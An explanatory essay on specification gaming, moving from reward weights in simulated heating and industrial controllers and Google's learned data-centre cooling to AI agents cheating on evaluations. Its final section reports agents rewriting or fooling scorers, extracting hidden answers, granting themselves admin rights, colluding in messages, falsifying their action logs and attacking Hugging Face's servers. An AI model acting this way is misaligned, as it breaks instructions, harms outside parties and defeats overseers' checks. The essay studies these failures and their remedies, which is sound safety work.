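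Better evidence against the objection comes from rewards that engineers use for ordinary purposes. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026) studies a heat pump in a simulated house in Brussels. The controllers minimise energy use plus a weighted penalty for each degree the house is outside its comfort range. At low weights the best choice is not to heat at all, which leaves the house an average of about 7 degrees outside that range over two weeks. At the simulated Danish fjord, by contrast, even the lowest safety weights did little harm.

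Liebeskind and colleagues deliberately chose low weights to see their effect, but other designers have little to guide their choice of weights. Liebeskind and colleagues cite a review of 79 studies of learned heating and cooling controllers, which found 68 reward structures whose weights the designers had chosen by trial and error.

The unheated house also shows that this failure doesn't require learning. One controller used model predictive control, calculating the best actions from a model of the house. It too left the heating off until the weight reached somewhere between 0.07 and 0.11. The learned controllers started heating at lower weights. The weight and the form of the objective affected energy use more than the choice of algorithm did.

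The researchers also tried making comfort a hard constraint. But the house could start outside the comfort range and had no cooling, so no controller could always satisfy the constraint. In practice it became a very large penalty, and every controller still violated it at times. The learned controllers used about 30 percent more energy than they did with the largest ordinary weight.

*From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) explains why the reward matters so much when a learned controller replaces an ordinary one. An ordinary controller works from the difference between the reading and the setpoint, and the learned controller's reward has to convey everything that difference did. Designers often keep a simple controller underneath to correct actions that would break a limit. This enforces the limit but gives the learned controller too little feedback about it in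 training, so some designers also add a penalty.

Gu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, criticise the standard reward of the Industrial Benchmark, a simulation for comparing controllers on problems like those of a factory. The controller should bring an output to a setpoint, here 70, with little energy use and wear. But the standard reward penalises only energy use and wear, which encourages inaction. A reward based only on the distance from the setpoint does not penalise effort, so it encourages the controller to swing between extremes. Gu and colleagues cite earlier work for both claims and did not test them. They work for Liveline Technologies, which applies AI to manufacturing and paid for the study.

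Gu and colleagues wrote a reward that combines all three aims. Under their weights, missing the setpoint by 10 is penalized as much as using 200 units of energy. They then trained 50 controllers with each of three algorithms. With two of the algorithms, controllers either did well or failed badly, and one controller drove the output to 100. That was a failure of learning rather than specification gaming, because the controller also scored badly on its reward. The best controller found two settings that saved energy. The researchers copied these into an ordinary controller, which then performed as well as the best learned one and far more reliably. Engineers can use learning in this way to find good settings without letting a learned controller run the plant.

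*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 surprising results from AI research and mostly excludes tests staged to provoke bad behaviour. A collection of surprising results can't show how common such behaviour is, but it does show that it can occur without researchers trying to provoke it.

The second part of the objection, about simplified worlds, is harder to answer. On a real slip road, passengers would complain and someone would move the car. Simulators also have bugs that reality lacks. Some Riverraid controllers exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of a level, which earned them a reward for survival without flying. But a real road may have loopholes that the simulator lacks, so simplification can also hide problems.

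The remedies have the same weakness, because researchers keep testing them on the same few simulators. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) reuses the traffic and epidemic simulators. A harder test would use a learned controller in a real plant, such as the one that cooled Google's data centres.

### The four questions

In most of these cases, as in the boat race, the controller met its objective and found the behaviour in training. The second question is harder to answer here than for the boat, because people can reasonably disagree about some of the results.

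| Case | Objective met? | Result wanted? | What found the behaviour | Learned controller? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip road | Yes, a higher average speed | No | Trial and error in training | Yes |
| Epidemic | Yes, little illness and few restrictions | No, if political cost counts | Trial and error in training | Yes |
| Insulin, proxy for health risk | Yes, a lower risk | Disputable, since the patient was healthier but paid more | Trial and error in training | Yes |
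| Insulin, proxy that favours saving money | Yes, a higher proxy reward | No | Trial and error in training | Yes |
| Unheated house | Yes, at a low weight on comfort | No | Trial and error, or calculation from a model | In part |
| Robot with a rug | Yes, almost every square looked clean | No | Trial and error in training | Yes |
| Industrial Benchmark, output at 100 | No, a very low reward | No | Training that went wrong | Yes |

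## A learned controller at work: cooling Google's data centres

In 2018 Google announced that a learned controller was running the cooling at several of its data centres, the warehouses of computers behind services such as Search and Gmail. These computers, or servers, give off heat, and they work less well or break if the room gets too hot. The controller had to remove the heat with as little energy as possible. Google reported energy savings of around 30 percent and described the system as safe and dependable.

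Water carries most of the heat away. Fans blow hot air from the servers across pipes of cold water, and the warmed water goes to chillers, which work like large refrigerators, and to cooling towers, which use evaporation. Running the towers harder reduces the load on the chillers, and the cheapest balance depends on the weather, the amount of heat and the number of machines running. Engineers usually program fixed rules for this, but simple rules can't find the best balance every time.

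*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how Google's controller took readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks trained on past data predicted how much energy different combinations of settings would use. The controller chose the combination predicted to use the least energy while staying within a list of safety limits. The data centre's local control system then checked the settings again before applying them.

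An earlier version, from 2016, only made recommendations. Operators learned some useful habits from it, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines, but carrying out the recommendations took too much effort. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) described the new version as managing the cooling "all by itself", although operators still supervised it and could switch it off.

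It is not certain that the program used reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's data centres as a confirmed use, for lack of a public primary source. The best evidence is indirect. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, most of whom worked at DeepMind or Google, describe a controller for two commercial buildings and write that its core algorithm is similar to the one in the data centres. In both systems, training produced the predictions, and people wrote the rule that picks the lowest one.

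### Why the controller did not switch everything off

In the commercial buildings, the controller used 50 sensor readings to choose 12 settings, such as water temperatures, pump flow and the number of chillers in use. Its reward was the negative of the cooling plant's energy use. The best policy for that objective alone is to turn the plant off, just as the controllers in the simulated house left the heating off.

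Everything else that people wanted from the plant therefore had to go into the limits. The engineers drew up 59 limits on the settings and 24 on the resulting sensor readings, with help from the building managers and Trane Technologies, which supplied the buildings' control systems. The two accounts describe similar safeguards, and each rules out a different bad way to save energy:

| Safeguard | What it prevents |
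|---|---|
| Limits on temperatures and other readings | Saving energy by letting the rooms warm up |
| Limits on settings | Running equipment outside its permitted range |
| At least two hours between switching chillers on and off | Saving a little energy by constantly restarting machines |
| Penalty on uncertain predictions | Choosing settings that look cheap only because the networks have little data on them |
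| Second check by the local control system | Applying a bad command after a mistake in the program or its list of limits |
| Automatic return to the fixed rules | Carrying on after a serious violation, or when no setting is acceptable |
| Operators' override | Harm that nobody put on the list, if operators notice it in time |

The building managers could have tolerated small violations of some limits, so penalties would have suited those limits better than constraints. But Luo and colleagues found it very hard to get the managers to name specific penalties. A program can always obey a limit on a setting by discarding the values outside it, but obeying a limit on a future temperature requires predicting that temperature correctly.

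Ten neural networks make each prediction, and their disagreement serves as a measure of uncertainty. Let $\mu_E(a)$ be the average of their predictions for the power that a combination of settings $a$ will use, and $\sigma_E(a)$ the standard deviation. Let $\mu_c(a)$ and $\sigma_c(a)$ be the same for a sensor reading with an upper limit $u_c$. The program generates up to 100,000 combinations and normally picks the one that minimises

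$$\mu_E(a)+\sigma_E(a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mu_c(a)+\sigma_c(a)\le u_c\ \text{ for every such limit}$$

In an invented example, the networks predict 400 kilowatts for one combination, with a standard deviation of 5, and 390 for another, with a standard deviation of 30. The scores are 405 and 420, so the program picks the first because its score is lower. A third combination has a predicted water temperature of 44.6°F, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The program discards it because the sum, 45.2°F, is above the limit of 45°F.

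This caution matters because a program that searches 100,000 options for the lowest prediction is likely to find the networks' worst mistakes. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) explains that data centres run by fixed rules go through few of the possible combinations of conditions and settings, so a model trained on their records can be badly wrong about the rest. Without the penalty, the controller might choose settings that save energy only in its own predictions. Some errors can still get through, because ten networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake.

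The controller also used about one decision in 20 as an experiment to collect new data. In these experiments, it favoured settings within the limits that looked promising but whose predicted results were uncertain.

### How much energy did it save?

| Place | Length of test | Compared with | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google data centre, recommendations, 2016 | One "typical day" shown | Recommendations switched off | 40% of cooling energy |
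| Google data centres, direct control, 2018 | Nine months | Past performance | 12%, rising to about 30%, per unit of cooling |
| Google server floor, 2018 | One day | A week of the old controllers | About 9% of the floor's cooling cost |
| University, 2022 report | Three months | Fixed rules on alternate days | 9% |
| Mixed-use building, 2022 report | Three months | Fixed rules on alternate days | 13% |

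The largest figures come from the weakest comparisons. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) shows a graph of a single day. The 30 percent figure comes from comparing the data centres with their own past, so it may include the effects of weather or maintenance. For example, cleaning a chiller's heat exchanger immediately makes the chiller more efficient, and in a comparison with the past, that improvement would be attributed to the controller.

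The trials in the commercial buildings were much better designed. The learned controller and Trane's fixed rules ran on alternate days, and the researchers excluded the first two hours after each switch. They compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. Trane had also tuned its rules beforehand, which made them harder to beat. The learned controller saved the least energy when the weather was hot and demand was high, probably because the equipment was then running near its maximum, which left little to optimise.

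In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues (2018) tested a different controller in a Google server room. It adjusted fans and water valves every 30 seconds, using a simple model learned from three hours of random changes within a safe range. A model learned from a week of the old controllers' records, 56 times as much data, was worse because those controllers rarely changed anything.

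This controller was penalised when the temperature departed from a setpoint, and only the fans and valves had hard limits. It still kept the temperature close to the setpoint most of the time. Lazic and colleagues attribute part of the possible saving to running the room slightly warmer, nearer its upper limit. Letting rooms warm up is therefore a good solution as long as somebody has set the limit correctly.

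### What the engineers had to correct

In early versions of the controller for the commercial buildings, the neural networks ignored the settings they were supposed to evaluate. The old rules had kept many settings constant, so the networks could predict energy use well from the other sensor readings alone. They were trained to reduce prediction error, and they did so without learning what changing the settings would do. This is a small example of specification gaming in a real project, where prediction error was a proxy for how well a model could guide decisions.

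The engineers tested the early networks on comparisons with known answers. Running two chillers uses more energy than running one when demand is low, and less when demand is high, but the networks predicted no difference. The engineers then gave the networks fewer inputs and trained them only on data from days when the learned controller was running the cooling, although they had about ten times as much data from the old rules. Some of these changes increased the prediction error, which the engineers accepted.

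The list of limits also needed work. Building managers could recognise a bad situation when they saw one, but they had never had to list every one in advance. Some of the limits they wrote contradicted each other, so no setting was acceptable and the controller produced no commands. Others were too tight and ruled out things the old rules did routinely. Engineers can find both kinds of mistake fairly easily, because the controller stops or saves less energy than it should. A missing limit is more dangerous, because the controller keeps running and may even save more energy.

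The learned controller also broke some limits on sensor readings, about as often as the fixed rules did. Some limits were so tight that both broke them. Some sensors stuck at one value, jumped suddenly or gave physically impossible readings, and some used different units from the limits.

One sensor problem led to behaviour that recalls Taum Sauk. The water in the main supply pipe had to stay at or below 45°F (about 7°C). Each chiller also had its own sensor, which in some cases read 2 degrees higher than the one in the pipe. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47°F, because the sensor in the pipe would then read 45. Luo and colleagues list this as an improvement, since the limit applied to the pipe. But if the pipe's sensor was reading low, the water was too warm and the controller was saving energy by exploiting a faulty sensor. They don't establish which sensor was right. In one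 example they plot, the readings jumped after someone recalibrated the chillers' sensors, which suggests that those had been wrong. The controller would have learned the same behaviour whichever sensor was wrong.

### What the objective still left out

The recommendations of 2016 aimed at a low value of power usage effectiveness (PUE), the energy used by the whole building divided by the energy used by the computers. The ratio has a loophole. Servers have their own fans, which normally count as part of the computers' energy and run faster when the room is warm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the computers use 1,000 kilowatts and everything else uses 120, so PUE is 1.12. If a warmer room saves 20 kilowatts of cooling but makes the servers' fans use 30 more, PUE becomes

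$$\frac{1{,}030+100}{1{,}030}\approx 1.10$$

The score has improved, but the building uses 10 kilowatts more. Evans and Gao used separate predictions of temperature and pressure to keep the recommendations within operating limits, which would restrict this trick but not necessarily prevent it. The 2018 account gives energy consumption as the quantity to minimise, which closes the loophole if that total includes the servers' fans.

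The reward in the commercial buildings had omissions of the same type as the dam controller's, though more modest ones. It covered only the plant that chills the water, which was too narrow a scope, at least in principle. Warmer water saves energy in that plant, but fans elsewhere in the building may then have to move more air to remove the same heat. The reward also left out water consumption, which may matter because one of the learned controller's main improvements was to make the cooling towers work harder. Lazic and colleagues, who did include water in their objective, mention that American data centres consumed about 626 billion litres in 2014. Luo and colleagues report no figures for water or for the building's other fans, so the effect on either is unknown.

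### Learned cooling in 2025 and 2026

The strongest recent result comes from a working data centre. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report that a controller they trained on existing records achieved savings of 14 to 21 percent in 2,000 hours of experiments, with no violations of safety or operating limits. Several of them worked for the company Global Data Solutions, so the test wasn't independent. In all the trials described here, the people who built the controller also measured its savings.

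Other researchers have compared ways of enforcing limits. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, describes a controller that first imitated existing behaviour and whose unsafe actions were corrected before they took effect. It broke temperature limits far less often than controllers that relied only on penalties in their rewards, and still saved substantial power. This supports Google's decision to keep the limits out of the reward.

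Much of the work is still cautious or confined to simulation. *LC-Opt* (2025), a set of simulated tasks for liquid-cooled supercomputers, includes a plan for moving a controller to real equipment in stages. After tests in simulation and on separate hardware, the controller would run in "shadow mode", where it receives live readings but its decisions are only logged for comparison with the existing system. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) argues that operators of the largest supercomputers would be reluctant to trust a program whose reasoning they can't inspect.

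Shadow mode can reveal a missing limit before it causes damage, if someone examines the decisions that differ from the existing system's. But the controller never changes a setting, so shadow mode can't show how the plant would have responded to those decisions.

### Official guidance on AI in industrial control

In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries, including the United States and Australia, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA, 2025), voluntary guidance on AI in systems that run physical equipment. The guidance mentions dams among the systems that can harm people. Most of its advice on control fits what Google had already done. It advises owners to test AI away from the working plant first, define safe operating ranges, and have a way to return to conventional automation or manual control, and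 it says staff should know how to check the AI's output against other sensors. The agencies also write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

CISA and its partners advise owners to limit active control by AI without a person in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Google, however, gave its controller direct control because operators found it too much work to carry out each recommendation. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, and an operator who has to approve them all may soon stop reading them. Their guidance allows for a compromise in which people step in when a reading crosses a threshold or conflicts with another sensor's.

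The guidance lists ten kinds of risk, including poor data, cyberattacks and operators losing their skills, but not a badly stated objective. The agencies say the list is not exhaustive, and they advise owners to verify that AI meets the organisation's objectives. That check wouldn't have helped the owners of the invented dam, because its controller fully met its objective.

An example in the guidance nevertheless shows how to write a better one. An imaginary company wants AI to detect generator failures 30 days in advance. A program could do this by predicting a failure every day, but the company's requirement that false alarms be rare rules this out.

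### How much a clean record proves

None of these accounts describes a learned controller that damaged a working plant by gaming its objective. They are good evidence that learned control can work safely for months when engineers set limits on it and keep the old rules ready. They are weaker evidence about rare events, such as the storm that ended the invented dam controller's months-long clean record. In the two commercial buildings, the learned controller was in charge for about 90 days in total. If it caused a serious failure once every 30 days on average, it would still have about a 5 percent chance of getting through 90 days without one. The trials can therefore rule out frequent failures, but not ones that happen once in ten years.

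Cooling is also an unusually forgiving task. Temperatures usually change slowly enough for the next decision, five minutes later, to correct a mistake, whereas a dam controller can't undo a flood. Operators can return to the fixed rules at any time. Sensors cover most of what matters, and the owners want to save energy, so the proxy is close to the goal.

The public record is incomplete too. Regulators and courts investigated Taum Sauk and Wivenhoe because the damage was obvious. If a learned controller let a server room overheat one night, the owner could repair the equipment and tell nobody. The agencies' guidance only encourages voluntary sharing of information about AI incidents in cybersecurity. Any database of AI incidents can include only the events that somebody made public. An entry would also have to record the controller's objective before anyone could tell gaming from an ordinary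 fault.

### The four questions

The successful trials don't meet the second test for specification gaming, because the owners wanted the result. The networks that ignored their settings are the clearest case here, but they were only part of a controller, and the engineers caught the problem.

| Case | Objective met? | Result wanted? | What found the behaviour | Learned controller? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
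| Google's data centres | Yes, less energy within the limits, by Google's account | Yes | Search over learned predictions | Yes |
| Two commercial buildings | Mostly, with some limits broken | Yes | Search over learned predictions | Yes |
| Networks that ignored the settings | Yes, a small prediction error | No | Training on data that rarely varied | Yes, as part of the controller |
| Chiller set to 47°F | Yes, by the sensor in the pipe | Yes, if that sensor was right | Search over learned predictions | Yes |

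## AI agents that cheated on their tasks in 2025 and 2026

Google's cooling controller could only choose settings within limits set by engineers. An AI agent with a command line can do much of what a person can do at a keyboard, sometimes including opening the program that will grade its work. In 2025 and 2026, agents rewrote tests, extracted hidden answers and, in one case, broke into another company's servers.

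### How a program marks an agent's work

A coding task usually consists of written instructions and a sandbox, an isolated computer on which the agent can run commands and edit files. A separate program called the scorer marks the result. If the task is to make some code faster, the scorer runs the code, compares its output with a known correct answer and measures how long the code took to run. Nobody has to read the code, so developers can mark huge numbers of attempts when they train a model by reinforcement learning and when they test it afterwards.

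In a typical security task, the agent has to break into a program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that the program protects. The scorer checks whether the flag is correct.

Both scores are proxies. A short measured time usually means the code is fast, but it can also mean that someone has interfered with the timer. A correct flag usually means the agent broke in as intended, but the agent may have found the flag some other way.

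### Changing the test instead of passing it

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gives detailed figures on this behaviour. METR, a nonprofit research group that measures what AI systems can do, tested OpenAI's o3 model on two sets of tasks, RE-Bench, which covers AI research, and HCAST, which covers a wider range of software work.

In one RE-Bench task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The scorer had already calculated the correct answer, so o3's program searched the scorer's memory for that answer and returned it. It also disabled the step that makes the timer wait for the processor to finish, so the program seemed to take almost no time. In another run, o3 redefined "equals" so that every comparison between its answer and the correct one returned true. In a third, it replaced the function that marked its work with one that always reported success.

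The counts below, from METR, are for an early version of o3.

| Task | Runs with cheating | All runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up a graphics program | 6 | 24 | 25% |
| Build a system that solves programming contests | 12 | 28 | 43% |
| Speed up a script for language models | 21 | 21 | 100% |
| RE-Bench, total | 39 | 128 | 30% |
| HCAST, total | 8 | 1,087 | 0.7% |

Cheating was about 40 times as common on RE-Bench as on HCAST. One likely reason is that RE-Bench let the model read the whole scoring function, which made weaknesses easier to find. RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and METR ran the model with different supporting software.

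The true rates may be higher. METR looked for cheating in two ways, by inspecting suspiciously high scores and by having another language model read the records. When it tried both methods on the same runs of an older model, it found five cases in total, but only two of them turned up with both methods.

### Asking the model not to cheat

The program that drove the boat in circles had no general knowledge of racing and so had no way to detect that it was doing anything wrong, but modern language models can describe what their designers want. After o3 produced the plan to copy the scorer's answer, METR asked it ten times whether the plan matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, though, it reliably answered that its cheating was acceptable.

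METR then added various sentences to the instructions for the task on which o3 had cheated in every run. It ran each version 20 times and counted how often the model's first response described a plan to cheat.

| Added to the instructions | Plans to cheat, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 |
| A request to use only methods the designer likely intended | 19 |
| "Please do not cheat" | 16 |
| "Please do not reward hack" | 14 |
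| A request to take no shortcuts, because the code would help Alzheimer's research | 14 |

The test shows that a polite request was far from enough to prevent cheating. It doesn't show that any of these sentences made cheating more or less likely, because with so few runs, a difference of two or three may be chance.

METR says models may treat such tests as puzzles in which an unconventional solution is part of the fun, especially in security tasks, which require hacking skills anyway. It also concedes that o3 could probably tell that the Alzheimer's story was contrived. However, people who took the same tests could earn more money by scoring higher, and METR knows of only one who cheated the way the models did. People also had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them.

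The model gained nothing from a high score on METR's tests, because METR was not training it. METR attributes the cheating to the model's earlier training, where the tasks were probably similar and cheating had earned reward. At the time, METR thought the cheating it had seen was fairly harmless, because the resulting programs usually failed in obvious ways.

### One model, three time horizons

A year later, cheating made one of METR's main measurements almost unusable. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same supporting software. In one task, the model's trial submissions included code that revealed information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

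METR was trying to measure the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. Length here means how long a person needs, so a model that succeeds at half of the tasks that take a person four hours has a four-hour horizon. The model itself may run for much more or less time than that, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out.

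| How METR counted cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

An invented example shows how much the counting rule can change the result. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person eight hours. It solves four honestly, fails three honestly and cheats in three. If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds 40 percent of the time and its horizon is below eight hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70 percent and the horizon is well above eight hours. If the cheating attempts are excluded, the rate is four out of seven, or 57 percent, and the horizon is a little above eight hours.

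No rule for scoring runs in which a model cheated gives the right answer, because nobody knows what the model would have done otherwise. Counting cheating as failure underrates a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success measures how well the model can get past a scorer. Leaving those runs out could skew the results, because models may cheat mostly on tasks they find hard. METR also lost all its data for several of the most informative long tasks this way.

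The gap matters because people use such measurements to decide how dangerous a model is. An 11-hour horizon is roughly on par with that of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. METR considered none of the three figures robust, so it turned to other evidence, as the operators at Three Mile Island should have done. It concluded from other benchmark scores, supplied by OpenAI, and from the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models.

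### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 agents that were trying to pass a test did serious harm outside it. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit security flaws. In each of the benchmark's 898 tasks, an agent must exploit a specified flaw in a program to obtain a flag. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI turned off several safeguards that it applies for customers. It relied on sandboxes to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other.

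The fullest account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that nearly all the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, while about 5 percent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 percent of its tasks are impossible because the named flaw doesn't let anyone reach the flag. Agents with impossible tasks looked for other ways to pass, and on 8 July some found they could leave messages for each other in a shared software service. Over the next five days, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

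Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything. Submitting those flags would have earned them full marks. But some agents had read the ExploitGym paper, which mentions a further check on whether the agent used the named flaw. OpenAI's version didn't include that check. In their reasoning, the agents assumed it did, and they spent days looking for ways to fool it.

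One of these efforts led them to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents joined an attack on its systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and the credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical account. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. OpenAI didn't notice suspicious activity on its own systems until 19 July, and linked it to Hugging Face a day later.

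### Answers or the scorer?

The first explanation was that the agents were looking for the answers. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that they had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for solutions that would let them pass. In August, OpenAI still described the behaviour as an attempt to cheat by finding solutions online.

METR concluded instead that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the scorer worked. The agents could already calculate the flags, and many were very confident that their tasks had no solution, so stolen answers would have been of little use. They were trying to learn from records of other ExploitGym runs how the scorer decided whether a flag was legitimate.

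METR's explanation fits the facts better, but it isn't certain. The records were so long that the investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although some of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. They found mistakes in its work, and they warn that its summaries may be too favourable to the agents. Different agents may also have had different reasons for joining the attack.

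The attack achieved nothing. During the period METR studied, the agents never found a general way to fool the check they imagined, and the real scorer would have accepted the flags they had on the first night.

### Gaming, disobedience or a badly isolated test

Specification gaming follows the literal wording of an objective. If the instructions explicitly prohibited the act, it was disobedience instead.

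In a small incident during OpenAI's training runs, an agent clearly gamed its task. It was instructed to publish a post on a practice social media site, and the saved post had to show an exact date and time. The site offered no way to set the time. OpenAI says the agent explored its computer, gave itself administrator rights and changed the time. The training program rewarded the agent for this. Much like the invented dam's setpoint, the instruction OpenAI quotes specified the result but not the method.

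When o3 planned to cheat after METR had written "Please do not cheat", it was disobeying an instruction. When METR left that sentence out, o3's behaviour was closer to gaming, though METR had tested its instructions on people and models to make sure they were clear. METR's definition of cheating for GPT-5.6 Sol covers both disobedience and gaming, because it includes using strategies that the task disallows and exploiting bugs in the test.

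The ExploitGym instructions allowed agents to use only the named flaw and warned that they would fail if they did anything else, so attacking another company was plainly not allowed. The agents often acknowledged this in their reasoning. One wrote that the task was to exploit the target, "not external HF", and paused. It continued after another agent sent it a message with the word "GO", which it treated as authorization. A few agents refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical".

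The attack was disobedience, but specification gaming during training may explain it. The written instructions and the score both specify an agent's objective in training, but only the score affects what it learns. If breaking the instructions raises the score often enough, training teaches the agent to break them. In another case OpenAI describes, an agent had to recreate software without access to the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high reward. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the research model.

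Some agents in the attack also put the group ahead of their own scores, which isn't gaming an objective in any ordinary sense. METR found that they ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the others. OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents in some settings, and believes that the unauthorized cooperation grew out of this.

One could argue instead that this was a badly run test. OpenAI had given agents with hacking skills impossible tasks, plenty of time and a sandbox with security flaws. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company also missed several warning signs or failed to act on them. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were doing the same,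 and the staff on duty advised that there was no need to stop it.

Weak isolation explains how the agents were able to do so much damage, and better isolation would have kept Hugging Face safe. But it doesn't explain why hundreds of agents used the opening even though their instructions excluded it. Taum Sauk had a similar combination of a false gauge and a useless backup.

The impossible tasks are the most important part of the argument. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. An unsolved task was therefore

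$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700}\approx 47$$

times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join in.

### Remedies and their measured effects

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks outside systems during ExploitGym tasks. It reports that running the model with the standing instructions and supporting software that customers get could reduce this tendency by a factor of more than 100. The result is preliminary and comes from the company's own test. It doesn't contradict METR's finding that better instructions changed o3's behaviour little, because OpenAI tested different models on a different kind of misbehaviour and changed much more than one sentence of the instructions.

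Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough when a developer runs tens of thousands of agents at once. If it had applied evenly to the 700 attackers, about seven would have remained. Those seven might still have caused harm, because individual agents made several of the key discoveries in July and passed them on.

OpenAI also tested two kinds of supervision on records of the incident:

- **Monitoring the reasoning.** A program reads the text that a model writes while working and alerts staff if something looks wrong. OpenAI's current system would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.
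- **Reviewing actions.** A second model checks risky commands before the agent can run them. In preliminary tests it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record.

Both results come from replaying an incident that OpenAI already understood and had used to improve its monitoring. A new kind of misbehaviour might be harder to catch. OpenAI had similar monitors in July, but they weren't running on these evaluations.

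Developers can also use such monitors in training to penalise the cheating they detect, but METR warns that this may teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. A drop in detected cheating would therefore be ambiguous. METR wrote in 2026 that it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. METR suggests instead using the monitor to find weaknesses in the scorer and repairing them, so that the cheating stops earning reward.

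OpenAI is also adding scorers that reward an agent for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely. The old scoring gave an agent no credit for giving up on an impossible task.

### An agent that can reach its own gauge

The invented dam controller also had a gap in its objective, but it had far less control over its score. Suppose the score depends on $x$, the state of the thing people care about, and $m$, the state of the device that measures it. A level controller can change $x$ by moving the gates, but it can't alter the gauge, so it can only get a reading of 50 metres by bringing the water to 50 metres. An agent with a command line may be able to change $m$ as well, and then it can get a perfect reading whatever the water level is.

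The agents in the Hugging Face incident developed a way to make the record of their actions show a different command from the one they had run. METR found this in at least 96 of about 1,300 records. All the examples METR found were small trials, and the agents' reasoning showed that they wanted to deceive the automated scorer, not people. At Taum Sauk, the gauge gave a false reading because its supports broke, but an agent that controlled the pumps and had access to the software that processes the readings could produce a false reading on purpose.

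An impossible goal also affects agents and simple controllers differently. In a storm too big for the invented dam, a level controller keeps applying its formula. The ExploitGym agents looked for options that nobody had listed. An agent that did the same at a dam might find a clever way to warn the city, or it might change the flood limit in the software.

The incidents described here all took place in software. Hugging Face could stop the attack by cancelling passwords and closing connections, but those measures wouldn't stop a flood.

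### The four questions

The answers depend on whether the objective is the score or the written instructions. The table treats the score as the objective and lists what the instructions ruled out in a separate column.

| Case | Objective met, by the score? | Result wanted? | Ruled out in words? | What found the behaviour | Learned controller? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 on METR's tasks | In many runs, though some attempts failed | No | Only in some versions of the instructions | Search during the task, probably after similar tricks had earned reward in training | Yes |
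| GPT-5.6 Sol on METR's tasks | Often enough to distort the measurement | No | In some tasks | Search during the task, probably after similar tricks had earned reward in training | Yes |
| Post with a set time | Yes | No | No, in the instruction OpenAI quotes | Trial and error in training | Yes |
| Attack on Hugging Face | No, it did nothing for the score | No | Yes, by the rule to use only the named flaw | Search by many agents, after training that had rewarded similar acts | Yes |
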